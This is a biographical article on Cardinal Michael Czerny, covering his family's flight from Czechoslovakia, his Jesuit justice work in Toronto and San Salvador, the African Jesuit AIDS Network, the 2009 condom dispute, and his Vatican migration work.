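# Cardinal Michael Czerny: from Jesuit social justice work to Vatican prefect

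## Family, Jesuit training and the Toronto centre, 1946–1989

Michael Czerny, born in Brno, Czechoslovakia, on 18 July 1946, is a Canadian Jesuit and cardinal. He directed a social justice centre in Toronto from 1979 to 1989, ran the human rights institute of the Central American University in San Salvador after soldiers murdered six Jesuits there, and then worked for ten years at the Jesuits' headquarters in Rome. From 2002 to 2010 he led the African Jesuit AIDS Network from Nairobi. He moved to the Vatican in 2010 as assistant to Cardinal Peter Turkson, and in January 2017 became one of two under-secretaries for migrants and refugees. Pope Francis made him a cardinal in 2019 and head of the Vatican's department for human development in 2022. He left that post on 1 September 2026 (International Catholic Migration Commission [ICMC], 2026). His successor, Sister Alessandra Smerilli, is the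 first woman to head the department, as O'Connell (2026) reported in June in *Pope Leo appoints Italian sister to top Vatican post*.

Some church terms recur in Czerny's career. The Jesuits, or Society of Jesus, are the Catholic religious order he joined in the 1960s. Their social apostolate is the order's organised work on poverty and injustice. Catholic social teaching is the body of Church documents on work, poverty, the economy, peace and the environment. Integral human development is the Catholic idea that development must serve the whole person and every person, not only raise income. The Roman Curia is the Church's central administration. A dicastery is one of its departments, comparable to a government ministry and headed by a prefect. Czerny headed the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development (the development dicastery), in operation since 1 January 2017. He first worked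 in its Migrants and Refugees Section, which Francis initially kept directly under himself. A cardinal is a senior cleric who advises the pope and, if under eighty, votes to elect the next one.

### The family's flight

Czerny connects his work with migrants to his own family's history. His coat of arms as a cardinal shows a family of four in a boat. In *Cardinal Czerny* (2019), a Vatican News interview about the war years, he explained that the boat stands both for refugees in general and for his family's crossing to Canada in 1948.

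Czerny's family was Catholic. His mother, Winifred Hayek, had Catholic parents but Jewish-born grandparents, and the German authorities who ruled Bohemia and Moravia from March 1939 classified her as Jewish. They ordered everyone they classified this way to surrender their valuables, found that she had kept some family jewellery, and convicted her of theft from the state. She was held for twenty months, a year of it in a women's prison in Leipzig and the rest in Terezín, the concentration camp north of Prague. Her husband Egon, who had no Jewish ancestry, refused to divorce her and spent the last eight months of the war in a forced labour camp.

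Czerny's mother lost her parents and her two brothers to Nazi persecution, as he recounted in a homily at Auschwitz in August 2022. His grandfather died in Terezín (America, 2022). The Germans took his grandmother and uncles from there to Auschwitz, then sent the uncles to labour camps, where he said they were "eventually murdered". His grandmother, Anna Hayek, died of typhus in 1945, and the family has never learned where she is buried, according to National Catholic Reporter. She left a painting on glass of the Flight into Egypt, the gospel story of Mary and Joseph escaping a murderous king with the infant Jesus. Czerny put the painting on the cards that marked his becoming a cardinal, and in the homily he called it "a premonition for my immediate family".

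Winifred did not call herself a Holocaust survivor. She thought the word Holocaust belonged to the Jewish community, and she identified as Catholic. Both parents rarely spoke of the war.

The Czernys left Czechoslovakia in 1948, as the Communists consolidated power. To enter Canada, they needed a sponsor there who would support them for a year if Egon found no work. A relative agreed and then withdrew. A businessman offered Egon a job, but then his factory burned down. Another Czech family, who had been in Montreal for barely two years, finally sponsored them. Czerny remembers the sponsor as a high-school classmate of his parents, but in The Catholic Register (2019) his brother Bob spoke of friends of friends. The family landed at Pier 21 in Halifax on 21 December 1948, and every year afterwards they telephoned or dined with their sponsors on that date. Officially they were ordinary legal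 migrants, but Bob said they "were in fact fleeing."

Czerny was two years old, so he can hardly remember the flight, and the symbolism dates from when he was already working on migration for the pope. But he grew up in the aftermath of the flight. Egon, an architect, never found time to requalify, so younger men with Canadian qualifications signed off on his designs. The family rarely spent Christmas alone, because other immigrants who had nobody joined them. These experiences seem a more plausible source of his later interests than the voyage, though he has honoured both by persuading a sculptor to include his parents' faces in a monument to migrants in St Peter's Square.

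### Becoming a Jesuit

The two brothers won scholarships to Loyola, Montreal's English-language Jesuit high school. In August 1963, aged seventeen, Michael entered the novitiate, the order's first stage of training, at Guelph in Ontario. Six months later he fell ill and his superiors sent him home, with the understanding that he could reapply if his health improved. It did, and he re-entered on 14 August 1964. Biographies therefore disagree about when he became a Jesuit. The timeline in The Catholic Register gives 1963, while others give 1964. A fellow novice nicknamed him Beaver for his love of hard work.

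He earned his first degree in 1968 at Gonzaga University, a Jesuit school in Spokane, Washington. Catholic News Service (2019) describes it as a joint degree in philosophy and literature and says he arrived at the University of Chicago the following year. He also studied theology in Chicago and Toronto, and Bishop Thomas Fulton ordained him a priest on 9 June 1973. He received his doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1978.

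Czerny earned his doctorate in the Committee on the Analysis of Ideas and Study of Methods, an unusual interdisciplinary humanities programme, now disbanded. Its founder was Richard McKeon, a philosopher whose work with UNESCO had helped inspire the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Czerny wrote his dissertation on dialogue between Marxists and Christians. The subject had practical importance because many more people then lived under explicitly Marxist governments, as the university's humanities magazine, Tableau, points out, and his parents had fled one. Czerny told the magazine that the programme gave him "flexibility and ability to think on my feet in different contexts". In Jesuits of Canada's *Jesuit Promotes Human Dignity, From Central America to the Holy See* (2015), he credited its "disciplined pluralism" with helping him in problem-solving, teamwork and dialogue. He made these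 remarks decades later, and alumni tend to speak well of their old departments. Still, the dissertation gave him practice he would need in taking an opposed system of thought seriously enough to talk with the people who hold it.

### Why the Jesuits opened justice centres

While Czerny was at Chicago, the Jesuits' highest legislative body, the General Congregation, held its 32nd meeting, from 2 December 1974 to 7 March 1975. The meeting's fourth decree, *Our Mission Today* (1975), redefined the order's mission as serving the faith, with work for justice as "an absolute requirement" of that service.

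Jesuits had run missions and schools for the poor for centuries, but the congregation went further. By calling justice a "requirement", it made justice part of what serving the faith means. Its argument, as Hollenbach (2025) reconstructs it in *Faith and Justice in 2025*, starts from the belief that God created every human being in his own image. Anyone who treats a person unjustly denies the dignity of that image, and so denies God in practice, whatever he professes. Preaching God while ignoring injustice is therefore a kind of contradiction. The delegates blamed poverty on economic, social and political structures, within nations and between them. They wanted justice to be the "integrating factor" of all Jesuit ministries, not a task left to specialists. The order reaffirmed that formula in 1995, and it appears in the Society of Jesus' *General Congregations 32 and 34*.

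Many people inside and outside the order were outraged. SJES (2026), the Jesuits' social justice secretariat in Rome, still writes of decades of creativity and "internal tensions". Avery Dulles, a Jesuit theologian and later a cardinal, feared that the decree in effect called every Jesuit to social ministry and would marginalize the sciences, the classics and the arts. Hollenbach, also a Jesuit, replied at the time that a Christian humanism which cares about human achievement must also care about human misery, and he points out that the decree puts union with God ahead of any human skill. This is a good answer to the charge that justice had crowded out faith, but a weaker one to Dulles's practical worry about where a limited number of men would spend their working lives.

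Other critics complained that the decree never defines justice. Hollenbach concedes that it has no formal definition but finds the elements of one in its concern with exclusion. He compares this idea of justice to the American bishops' "basic justice" of 1986, which requires that everyone have at least a minimum of participation in the life of the community.

Research centres followed fairly naturally. If poverty is caused by social structures rather than bad luck, giving alms is not enough. Someone has to find out which structures are responsible in a particular city and who keeps them in place, and a busy parish priest has neither the time nor the training. Bill Ryan, a Canadian Jesuit, told The Catholic Register that people had tended to see their spiritual life as private and their working life as public, and that the order came to see the two as inseparable. The same article reports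 about 125 Jesuit justice centres worldwide.

### The Jesuit Centre for Social Faith and Justice

The Jesuit Centre for Social Faith and Justice opened in Toronto in 1979, four years after the decree, and its name included the decree's two key terms, "faith" and "justice". Czerny founded it with another Jesuit, Jim Webb, and was its first director. The centre was in South Riverdale, in Toronto's east end.

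The centre had four sections, covering Latin America, Canada, refugees (through the Jesuit Refugee Service, the order's agency for displaced people) and ecology (at a Jesuit property in Guelph). Connexions' *Jesuit Centre for Social Faith and Justice* (2016), an entry in a Canadian directory of activist groups, lists its purposes as peace in Central America, fair treatment of refugees and social justice at home. The staff pursued these through research, courses, lobbying, exhibits and a quarterly called *The Moment*, on a budget of between $100,000 and $500,000. The entry names a later director, so the figures may not fit Czerny's years. It made sense to combine work on Central America and refugees in the 1980s, when civil wars in the region were driving people north.

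In 1986 the centre also started the Moment Project, in which more than a hundred community activists from across Canada met to compare ways of analysing a political situation. Its manual, *Naming the Moment* (1989), sold out and went into a second printing.

### Social analysis, step by step

The Toronto centre called its method "social analysis". *Notion and Steps of Social Analysis*, by the Jesuits Banawiratma and Müller (1999), distinguishes two senses of the phrase. In the narrow sense, it is an attempt to describe a social problem objectively, regardless of who describes it or why. In the broad sense, which the centre practised, the description is tied to an attempt to change the situation.

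*Getting Started on Social Analysis in Canada* (Czerny and Swift, 1984) is a 174-page illustrated handbook for beginners, published by Between the Lines in Toronto. Co-author Jamie Swift worked with the centre on its research and publications. Some lists date the book to 1988, which Connexions records as the year of the third edition. The book's abstract and chapter list outline the procedure.

The reader begins with a matter of daily life. Chapters cover health care, housing, the supermarket, unemployment, microtechnology, old age, women's poverty and Native people's efforts to protect their land. Theory comes a little at a time between these cases, so the reader has already done some analysis before considering what analysis is. A chapter called "Social Analysis Again" follows three basic issues, and a chapter on media and ideology follows four economic ones.

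The book approaches the environment through one community's response to lead pollution, starting with what happened to the people there. The reader then identifies the major actors and what each stands to gain or lose. In such a dispute, these would normally include the company that emits the lead, the families who live nearby and the officials who set the limits, all with competing interests. This step changes the question from "why is there lead in the soil?" to something like "who benefits from leaving it there?" The chapter then provides analytical tools and further questions to help readers connect the case to other concerns and to the wider Canadian economy. For instance, a reader might ask why homes near a smelter are cheap, which leads back to the chapter on housing.

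This process also needs a moral standard, since a list of competing interests doesn't settle whose should prevail. The chapter on energy explicitly judges Canada's energy policy and its preference for megaprojects against the ideal of a "just, participatory and sustainable society".

The last step is to act with other people. The University of Guelph Bookstore's description of the fourth edition of *Getting Started on Social Analysis in Canada* contrasts collective action with a world in which "individual solutions are increasingly commonplace". That edition came out in 2003, long after Czerny had left, but the aim of collective action fits the centre's earlier work.

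The abstract does not name the community with the lead problem, but South Riverdale is a good guess. Residents there had been fighting lead pollution since before the book appeared, and Connexions' *Lead Pollution* lists a chronology of the struggle from 1980.

An obvious objection is that the method partly determines the answer in advance. A reader told to look for winners, losers and structural forces will probably find them, and is less likely to blame a problem on bad luck or an honest mistake. That would be a defect in a purely analytical work, but Czerny and Swift were writing for people who meant to act, and for a centre whose parent order had already voted on a position about the causes of poverty. Four editions in nineteen years suggest that the book found readers, but not whether it helped any neighbourhood get its soil cleaned up sooner.

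### After the first ten years

The centre ceased most of its operations in 1996 for lack of funds, and former supporters set up a separate Centre for Social Justice to carry on the work. The Jesuits' own successor, the Jesuit Forum, took its lasting shape in 2007 under Bill Ryan and favoured listening circles over research. In April 2026, Scott and Burwell (2026) announced in *Closure of the Jesuit Forum for Social Faith and Justice* that the Forum would close that summer. Jeffrey Burwell, who heads the Canadian Jesuits, cited limited resources and a wish to consolidate the order's justice work. Part of the Forum's income will pay for a part-time post at Canadian Jesuits International.

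Czerny had begun to look beyond Toronto well before the money ran out. From October 1987 to January 1988 he lived in Czechoslovakia, partly to see the country of his birth and partly, he said, for "first-hand experience of life under communism". He met Jesuits who worked in near-secrecy. The head of the Czech province kept his office in his mother's house, and another priest had worked as a janitor for years. Czerny returned for a few weeks in April 1989, months before the regime fell. In the same period he lived in Trosly-Breuil, France, in the founding community of L'Arche, where people with and without intellectual disabilities share a home.

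He was director until 1989, and his next post was in San Salvador. Thirty years later he told The Catholic Register that he couldn't imagine having taken on AIDS in Africa without what he had learned "beginning in south Riverdale".

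## El Salvador, Rome and the African Jesuit AIDS Network, 1989–2010

In the early hours of 16 November 1989, Salvadoran soldiers entered the campus of the Central American University (UCA) in San Salvador and killed six Jesuits, their cook Elba Ramos and her teenage daughter Celina. The soldiers belonged to the Atlacatl Battalion, an elite army unit trained by the United States. El Salvador had been in civil war since 1980. Five days before the killings, the FMLN, a coalition of five guerrilla organisations, had launched its largest offensive and occupied working-class districts of the capital.

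The main target was the rector, Ignacio Ellacuría, a philosopher who had called for a negotiated peace since the war began and had carried messages between the two sides. *A Breach of Impunity* (Artucio, 1992), a report for the International Commission of Jurists, describes how the army took over the radio stations and broadcast callers who wanted Ellacuría beheaded. On 13 November soldiers searched the Jesuits' residence. They were polite and took no interest in the books and papers, so the priests thought the search was routine. The men who came back two nights later brought a Soviet-made AK-47 so that the guerrillas would be blamed, and left a sign claiming the killings for the FMLN.

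A Truth Commission later found substantial evidence that Colonel René Emilio Ponce, then head of the joint military command, gave the order to kill Ellacuría "and to leave no witnesses", as the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights recorded in 1999. Elba and Celina Ramos had moved into the residence for safety when the fighting started.

### Czerny's posts at the UCA

Czerny came with a solidarity delegation and was one of the first Jesuits to arrive from abroad. José María Tojeira, then head of the Central American Jesuits, told Cubías (2019) that he was about to ask the order's superior general for volunteers when Czerny offered to come. "There was a good chance, we thought, that he might end up shot," Len Altilia, a fellow Canadian Jesuit, recalled in The Catholic Register's *The Czerny timeline*.

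He succeeded Segundo Montes, one of the murdered priests, as director of the university's human rights institute, IDHUCA, which Montes had founded in 1985. He also succeeded Ellacuría as vice-rector for social outreach, the university's work beyond its classrooms. Ellacuría had held that post while serving as rector. Ignacio Martín-Baró, a social psychologist who died with them, had been vice-rector for academic affairs, as both Artucio and Loyola University Chicago's *Fr. Martín-Baró* record.

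Accounts of his dates differ. The Holy See Press Office's *CZERNY Card. Michael, S.I* lists him as director of the institute from 1990 to 1991 and vice-rector in 1991, while Tableau says he held both posts for two years. The published text of a lecture he gave in November 1990 lists both titles in a footnote, but it also cites works from 1991, so it shows only that the posts overlapped by then. America (2019) says he left for Rome in 1992. Most likely, he visited in late 1989, directed the institute from 1990, held both posts by 1991 and left in 1992. He also taught philosophy and helped in a parish.

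### Counting abuses while the two sides negotiated

Czerny told Tableau that the institute's job was to provide a "reliable public way of knowing what was going on". This was difficult in a country where the army had first blamed its enemies for the UCA murders. The institute collected reports of killings, arrests and disappearances, counted them month by month, and published the totals with a commentary.

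IDHUCA's *Los derechos humanos durante 1990*, its review of Czerny's first year, shows why monthly counts were useful. On 26 July 1990 the government and the FMLN signed a human rights accord in San José, Costa Rica, under United Nations auspices. Political killings attributed to death squads or people linked to the security forces had risen from 11 in May to 27 in July, which the institute interpreted as a hardening of positions before the talks. Arrests then fell from 74 in July to 26 in August and 28 in September, but rose to 53 in October. The signing or the first two months' figures alone would have given too optimistic a picture.

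The institute also counted guerrilla abuses, including kidnappings and an October attack on the army's headquarters in which badly aimed devices hit civilian homes and killed two children. Its sympathies were well known because its own founder had been killed, so including these abuses mattered for its credibility.

It is hard to establish how much the figures influenced the peace talks. Czerny has said that the institute contributed to the UN-led negotiations by documenting and denouncing violations, a claim that America and Jesuits of Canada both attribute to him. The Holy See Press Office goes further and says he offered the United Nations his services as a mediator. Neither Tojeira nor Rodolfo Cardenal, another UCA colleague, mentions mediation when describing Czerny's work, and the more modest version is easier to believe. The San José accord did provide for a UN mission to verify human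 rights on the ground, and such a mission needs local records to start from.

Czerny explained the thinking behind this work at a conference in Banff, Alberta, in November 1990. In the lecture, printed as *Teología de la Liberación y derechos humanos*, he divided El Salvador's population into three groups of about two million: those with some middle-class security, those whose work barely paid for basic goods, and those who could not afford even these. He argued that human rights are a minimum, and that the first of them is the right to life of the poor. He took from Ellacuría the suspicion that talk of universal rights can protect what the strong already own if it ignores how people live.

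Czerny argued that putting the poor first does not make rights partial, because securing food and safety for the majority does not require torturing or dispossessing a minority. The argument is convincing about torture but less so about property, since land reform does take something from some people, and Czerny doesn't address that case in the lecture. Liberation theology, the Latin American movement that reads Christianity from the standpoint of the poor, supplied what he called the maximum, the view that life is a gift from God and that believers may have to die defending it.

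He also worried about what would happen after the war. He said the war was El Salvador's last point of contact with the outside world, and that once it ended, the country might sink into a poverty that people abroad could not distinguish from poverty anywhere else.

### The trial of September 1991

The trial of nine soldiers for the UCA murders opened in San Salvador on 26 September 1991 and lasted three days. One defendant had fled. Seventeen foreign observers attended, an exceptional number for a criminal trial.

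Colleagues give Czerny much of the credit for the foreign presence. Cardenal told the magazine America that "thanks to his contacts in the international community" a distinguished group came and then testified to procedural fraud. Tojeira says the Jesuit provincial's office handled the case inside the country while Czerny ran the international side and brought in experts, among them an Argentine colonel. Tojeira remembers some of them addressing the jury, but no witness spoke at the public hearing. The colonel was probably José Luis García, a military expert whom the Inter-American Commission quotes. He testified on 27 May 1991, while the judge was still gathering evidence. Artucio, who observed for the International Commission of Jurists, thanks the institute for documents and practical help.

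Court staff first read the case file aloud for fifteen hours. The jurors sat behind a screen to protect them from reprisals and heard each confession about three times, because the law also required statements from two people who had witnessed it. They did not hear that the defendants had since retracted those confessions before the judge. Outside, more than 200 army supporters played the national anthem and military taps through loudspeakers audible in the courtroom.

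The jury found Colonel Guillermo Benavides, who had commanded the security zone around the campus, guilty of all eight murders. It convicted Lieutenant Yusshy Mendoza only of killing Celina Ramos. It acquitted the other seven, six of whom had confessed.

IDHUCA published a long criticism, which the Central American magazine Envío reprinted in *The Jesuit Case* (1991). The institute thought the result made no legal sense. Celina and her mother died together, from the same bullets, so a man responsible for one death was responsible for both. If the jurors had excused the Atlacatl men for obeying orders, they had ignored the principle, found in both Salvadoran law and the Nuremberg trials, that an order to commit an obvious crime excuses nobody. The institute feared other soldiers would conclude that they could safely carry out any order.

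It also doubted that the case could set a precedent. The army had handed over nine names by a process it never explained and then withheld further evidence. Foreign diplomats were watching and American military aid was at stake, and none of this would be true the next time soldiers killed somebody less well known.

The UCA was a party to the prosecution, so IDHUCA was hardly a neutral critic. But Artucio, who relied on some of its documents though he insisted he was independent, also called the verdict arbitrary. Joe Moakley, the US congressman who led a congressional inquiry into the murders, said senior Salvadoran officials had told him before the trial that the jury would convict Benavides and free the others. That is more damaging than any argument about logic, though he admitted he could not prove interference.

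Even so, no Salvadoran court had previously convicted an officer of Benavides's rank for killing civilians, and the Jesuits interpreted the verdict as implicating whoever had given him his orders. The Truth Commission's findings about Ponce supported this interpretation. Nearly three decades later, a court in Spain convicted a former colonel, Inocente Montano, of planning and ordering the murders of the five Spanish victims, as Catholic Review reported.

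### Later ties to San Salvador

Cardenal and Tojeira both say that Czerny has sent the UCA a message every 16 November. In his 2021 letter, he wrote of "the serious deterioration of the lives of the poor" and of weakening political institutions, and noted that the university's own research had already drawn attention to both (Capelli, 2021, *Cardinal Czerny remembers martyrdom of Jesuits in El Salvador*).

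He went back for the thirtieth anniversary, by then a cardinal, and read an essay on martyrdom, *A treinta años del martirio de nuestros compañeros jesuitas* (2019). Catholic tradition holds that a martyr dies because the killer hates the faith. But the men who murdered Salvadoran priests and bishops were mostly Catholics themselves, in a country that was then about 90 per cent Catholic. To explain how they could hate the faith, Czerny adopts Vincenzo Paglia's view that a man can profess Christianity and still hate the faith as poor people live it. Paglia promoted the sainthood cause of Óscar Romero, the archbishop shot dead while saying Mass in 1980. As evidence, Czerny argues that the killers could have murdered the unprotected priests quietly but chose public cruelty to frighten believers into giving up.

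He would extend the idea to people killed for defending the environment, whose killers, in his view, act out of hatred of creation. But he refuses to call the Jesuits heroes, revolutionaries or simple victims of the system. They played handball, went to the beach and got angry with their superiors.

Czerny says that nobody can be a martyr without full awareness and freedom, and that a person who lacks these is a victim. Ellacuría and his colleagues knew the risk and stayed, but Elba and Celina Ramos were sheltering from gunfire. His definition would seem to exclude the Ramoses, although the essay's full title includes them in the martyrdom.

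In November 2024, while Czerny was in San Salvador for a meeting of Central American bishops, a journalist asked him about reports that the government was dismissing public employees after protests over frozen pay scales. His answer was cautious for a former director of IDHUCA. He said he was not "well informed" about particular Salvadoran issues, but added that governments always defend a measure as necessary, so the local church must look closely at whether fundamental rights are at stake, according to El Salvador Now's *Vatican Official Urges Salvadoran Church to Ensure No Violations of Fundamental Rights* (2024).

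### Ten years at the Jesuit headquarters

From 1992 to 2002 Czerny was secretary for social justice at the Jesuits' headquarters in Rome, where his office supported the order's social apostolate worldwide. According to the Holy See Press Office, he took part in the General Congregation of 1995 and served on a commission of inquiry that the United Nations sent to Haiti after a military coup against the elected president. His part in the congregation suggests that he had a voice in the order's policy, and his work on Haiti suggests that his experience in El Salvador was still in demand. This is the most thinly documented period of his career, and neither fact shows much about how he ran the office or what it published.

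### Building the African Jesuit AIDS Network

Jesuits in Africa had been running AIDS ministries for about a decade when their superiors decided to connect them. On 21 June 2002 the superiors' conference, JESAM, created the African Jesuit AIDS Network (AJAN), with Czerny as founding director. He set out its three tasks in a message for the twentieth anniversary, published by AJAN:

- In each country, bring the Jesuits already involved into a working group, and develop a ministry rooted among people who suffer and attentive to local culture and faith.
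- Link these national groups, step by step, into a continental network able to speak and act together.
- Cooperate with other organisations and the wider Church by sharing information, expertise and money.

The order of the first two matters because a headquarters that began by designing a programme for the whole continent would have had nobody to carry it out, and the existing projects differed a great deal. AJAN was therefore a coordinating body. Its office was in Kangemi, a very poor settlement on the edge of Nairobi, and much of the work fell to "regents", young Jesuits doing a period of practical service before they finish their studies. Elphège Quenum, who arrived as a regent in 2003 and later directed the network, remembered Czerny as a man "who did not spare a single energy". Czerny also taught at Hekima College, a Jesuit school of theology in Nairobi.

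The figure of 30 countries reported for AJAN's reach reflects the spread of Jesuit work, much of which predated the network. *America* describes Czerny as monitoring and coordinating Jesuit AIDS work already under way in 30 African countries, and Catholic News Agency's *Italian Jesuit Magazine plays down announced change in Church's Condom position* (2006) says Jesuits were active in almost thirty.

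AJAN's public accounts of its history give no totals for patients treated, people tested or money spent. At the tenth anniversary, Michael Lewis, the president of JESAM, which had created AJAN, thanked foreign donors and said the network had reached "a number of important objectives", but he gave no figures (Agenzia Fides, 2012). No independent evaluation of AJAN's results seems to have been published. This is common for small church networks, and coordination is difficult to evaluate, but it means the case for AJAN's success depends on the testimony of people who worked in it.

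Czerny's account of the epidemic drew a good deal on the social analysis he had practised in Toronto. He called AIDS the greatest threat to Africa since the slave trade, and described poverty as both its cause and its consequence. In an interview excerpted in America's *Other Comments on AIDS and Condom Use in Africa*, he said that if Africa found its rightful place in the world economy, "AIDS will go away". He told The Catholic Register in 2007 that it was "scandalous and shameful" for the rich countries of the G8 to give less than 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Poverty does help HIV to spread, but better terms of trade would not have eliminated a virus that some 22 million people in sub-Saharan Africa already carried.

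### The dispute over condoms

On 17 March 2009, on the flight to Cameroon, a journalist told Pope Benedict XVI that many considered the Church's approach to AIDS unrealistic and ineffective. Benedict answered that distributing condoms could not overcome the problem and increased it. The Vatican revised his wording in the official transcript (Reese, *Pope, Condoms and AIDS*, 2009), but the remark had already made headlines. Eight days after the flight, Czerny published a defence, *The Pope and AIDS in Africa* (2009).

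Czerny treats condom use in a single sexual act as a separate question, which the public debate had not done. He grants that a condom, used correctly, reduces the risk of infection, and that people who use condoms consistently are less likely to get or transmit HIV. He says the Church still cannot recommend them outside marriage, because telling people to avoid adultery but use a condom if they fail shows no confidence in them. When one or both spouses have HIV, he wants priests to help the couple form their own consciences, without a ready-made solution. He says a husband who refuses a test, insists on sex and cites Church teaching against condoms "is not entitled to claim the moral high ground".

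Czerny also asks whether promoting condoms lowers infection across a whole population. He accepts that it has worked outside Africa and in identifiable groups such as sex workers and gay men. But he says there is no evidence that it has worked in general populations, where greater availability and use go along with higher infection rates. He offers two explanations. People who feel protected may take more risks, and condom campaigns draw money and attention away from encouraging later first sex and fewer partners, which he says works better.

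His sources for these claims vary in strength. He cites a magazine interview with Edward Green, who directed an AIDS prevention research project at Harvard, for the lack of evidence, and an article in *National Review* for the link with higher infection rates. His best source is a 2008 paper in *Science* by Malcolm Potts, Daniel Halperin and eight other specialists. They concluded that, even after years of promotion, consistent condom use in sub-Saharan Africa had not become common enough to measurably slow new infections. He also cites a 2009 paper in which Green, Timothy Mah and colleagues urged prevention programmes to concentrate on reducing multiple and overlapping partnerships.

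If all of this is right, it supports the claim that condom promotion had disappointed in Africa's general epidemics and that partner reduction deserved more of the effort. It does not show that condoms made matters worse, which is what Benedict had said. Promotion could have failed because too few people used condoms consistently, without condoms doing any harm. Condoms and infection could also be correlated because governments and donors sent the most condoms to the places with the worst epidemics. Green backed the pope but still wanted condoms in Africa as part of a combined strategy, according to the BBC's *The pope was right about condoms, says Harvard HIV expert* (2009).

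Most critics were less patient with the distinction. *The Lancet* blamed the pope's remark on ignorance or ideological manipulation. POZ's *Activists Respond to Pope's Criticism of Condoms* (2009) reported that Quentin Sattentau, an Oxford immunologist, called it "a major step backwards" and expected it to increase infections. He pointed to the large body of evidence that condoms reduce the risk of infection. This only partly answers Czerny, who had conceded the point for individuals. Belgium's parliament passed a resolution calling the pope's comments "unacceptable", and the Vatican replied that reporters had taken them out of context.

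The objections from Catholics working in Africa are harder for Czerny to answer, because he had written that most Africans, Catholic or not, agreed with the pope. POZ's *African Churches Split With Pope's Condom Stance* (2009) describes fourteen South African nuns who worked with HIV-positive people and formed a group to protest against the Church's position, and a Catholic nurse in Angola who thought that failing to recommend condoms condemned people to almost certain death. Kevin Dowling, a South African bishop, had made the pastoral case a year earlier, in remarks to US News that a reader quoted beneath Czerny's interview in *America*. Dowling believed in abstinence and fidelity too, but after years of sitting with dying women in their shacks, he found that promoting these ideals "does not meet the need".

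Czerny knew about such women. In the same interview he said that sex in Africa was often coerced, and that much HIV passed from older men to poor girls who needed a blouse or money for a phone. He saw this as a reason the condom "is not the answer", since a girl in that position can hardly insist on one, but she can hardly insist on abstinence either. That leaves his argument about poverty, and reducing poverty would take decades to help her.

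The controversy did not damage his standing in Rome. In September 2009 Benedict named him one of about thirty experts to assist the bishops at the October synod on Africa, according to Vatican Radio's *Jesuit Speaks about the Church's Response to Aids in Africa* (2009). The following year Cardinal Turkson brought him to the Vatican.

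## Migration work in the Vatican and appointment as cardinal, 2010–2021

Peter Turkson, a Ghanaian cardinal, headed the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, the Vatican office that dealt with human rights, war and economic justice. In 2010 he asked Czerny to be his personal assistant, according to Catholic News Service. Czerny stayed for six years, attending conferences and meetings, writing speeches and sometimes travelling with the cardinal. Jesuits of Canada quoted him in 2015 as saying that he was always drawing on contacts from fifty years in the order.

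It is hard to tell how much Czerny contributed to what Cardinal Turkson said while he was Turkson's speechwriter. The question matters most for *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on the environment. Thomas Reese, an American Jesuit, told Catholic News Service that many people believe Czerny was a principal drafter. That is hearsay, but it could be true, since Francis told reporters in August 2014 that Turkson had given him a first draft. The encyclical's central idea, that poverty and environmental damage have to be tackled together, also fits the lead-pollution chapter of Czerny's Toronto handbook, but many other Catholics thought the same. Nobody seems to have identified a passage as his.

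### A department with an exception

Francis (2016), in *Humanam Progressionem*, merged four councils into the new development dicastery from 1 January 2017: Justice and Peace, Cor Unum (which handled charity), the council for migrants and travelling people, and the council for health care workers. His stated reason was that the Holy See must keep adapting its institutions to the people they serve. According to a preface to Francis's *Statutes of the Dicastery to Promote Integral Human Development*, the Council of Cardinals, which advised him on reform, had recommended the change. The merger also made practical sense, because a family fleeing a war may need food, a doctor, a lawyer and a parish, and each need had previously fallen to a different office.

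Turkson became prefect, but Francis kept control of the migration section. He told a gathering of popular movements in November 2016 that the section would be directly under the pope "at least for a while" because the situation was disgraceful. He said the only word for it was "shame", which had come to him on Lampedusa, the Italian island where many migrants land. The arrangement was for five years, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Dicastery*. Czerny, who had been Turkson's assistant, therefore worked inside Turkson's department but answered to the pope.

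He shared the job with Fabio Baggio, an Italian priest of the Scalabrinians, an order founded to serve migrants. Francis named both men under-secretaries in December 2016. Their published work shows no fixed division of labour. They signed the section's guidance jointly, and either might present it in public. Baggio's name was listed first until Czerny became a cardinal, after which Czerny's was listed first. Both men remained under-secretaries. Allyson Larkin, a Canadian professor who took students to visit the office, told The Catholic Register that it was "super multicultural" and "not filled with elderly priests and nuns".

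### Twenty points for the United Nations

The section's first large task was to contribute to two global compacts, one on refugees and one on migration, which the UN's member states had agreed in September 2016 to draft by the end of 2018. The section consulted bishops' conferences and Catholic aid organisations and drew up twenty proposals, which Francis approved. The Migrants & Refugees Section's *Towards the Global Compacts on Migrants and on Refugees 2018* (2018) prints them twice, in plain language for parishes and in legal language for governments. A later edition, the Migrants & Refugees Section's *Towards the Global Compacts 2018* (2018), notes that the Holy See formally submitted the legal version to the UN, which posted it in six languages.

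The points fall under four verbs from Francis: welcome, protect, promote and integrate. Under "welcome", the section wanted governments to end collective expulsions and never return anyone to danger. It opposed lists of "safe countries", because a country that is safe for most people may be unsafe for a particular applicant. It asked for more humanitarian and student visas, private sponsorship, and family reunification that includes grandparents and siblings.

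To protect migrants, the section called for forbidding employers to keep workers' passports and letting migrants report abuse without risking deportation. It also wanted children to go to school whatever their legal status, and asylum seekers to have the right to work from the time they register. The points under "integrate" included citizenship at birth, no new language requirements for applicants over fifty, and legal status for long-term residents. Some points also concerned existing residents, such as a proposal that donor countries reserve part of their refugee aid for poor local families.

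The section's single line on citizenship at birth made a very large request. Most European countries do not automatically grant citizenship to the children of foreigners, and the section offered no argument that might persuade them to do so.

Local churches had the more modest task of choosing the points that suited their country, using them in homilies and schools, and finding and talking to the officials responsible for the negotiations. This was sensible because the Holy See is only an observer at the UN and cannot vote, while a national bishops' conference can sometimes get a meeting with a minister.

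Baggio (2018), in *Responding to Refugees and Migrants. Twenty Action Points*, said that the section was gratified to find many principles and commitments in the July 2018 draft of the migration compact "consistent with the Holy See's recommendations". This does not show that the section influenced the draft, because many of the section's twenty points restate existing treaties on refugees and children, and any UN text on migration would have overlapped with them. The section had also wanted both compacts to include targets and reporting mechanisms. States agreed to review the migration compact periodically, but it is not binding. *Vatican urges adoption of global compacts on migration, refugees* (America, 2018) reported that in December 2018 the section described the compact as "a menu or a toolkit" from which states could choose.

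The same statement urged countries to adopt both compacts but recorded reservations about the migration text. The Vatican objected to references to "sexual and reproductive health services", which could include abortion, and to a package of emergency health measures that includes condoms. Czerny had defended the Church's position on condoms nine years earlier in his article on Africa, and his office was now defending it again, as a minor point in a broadly favourable statement.

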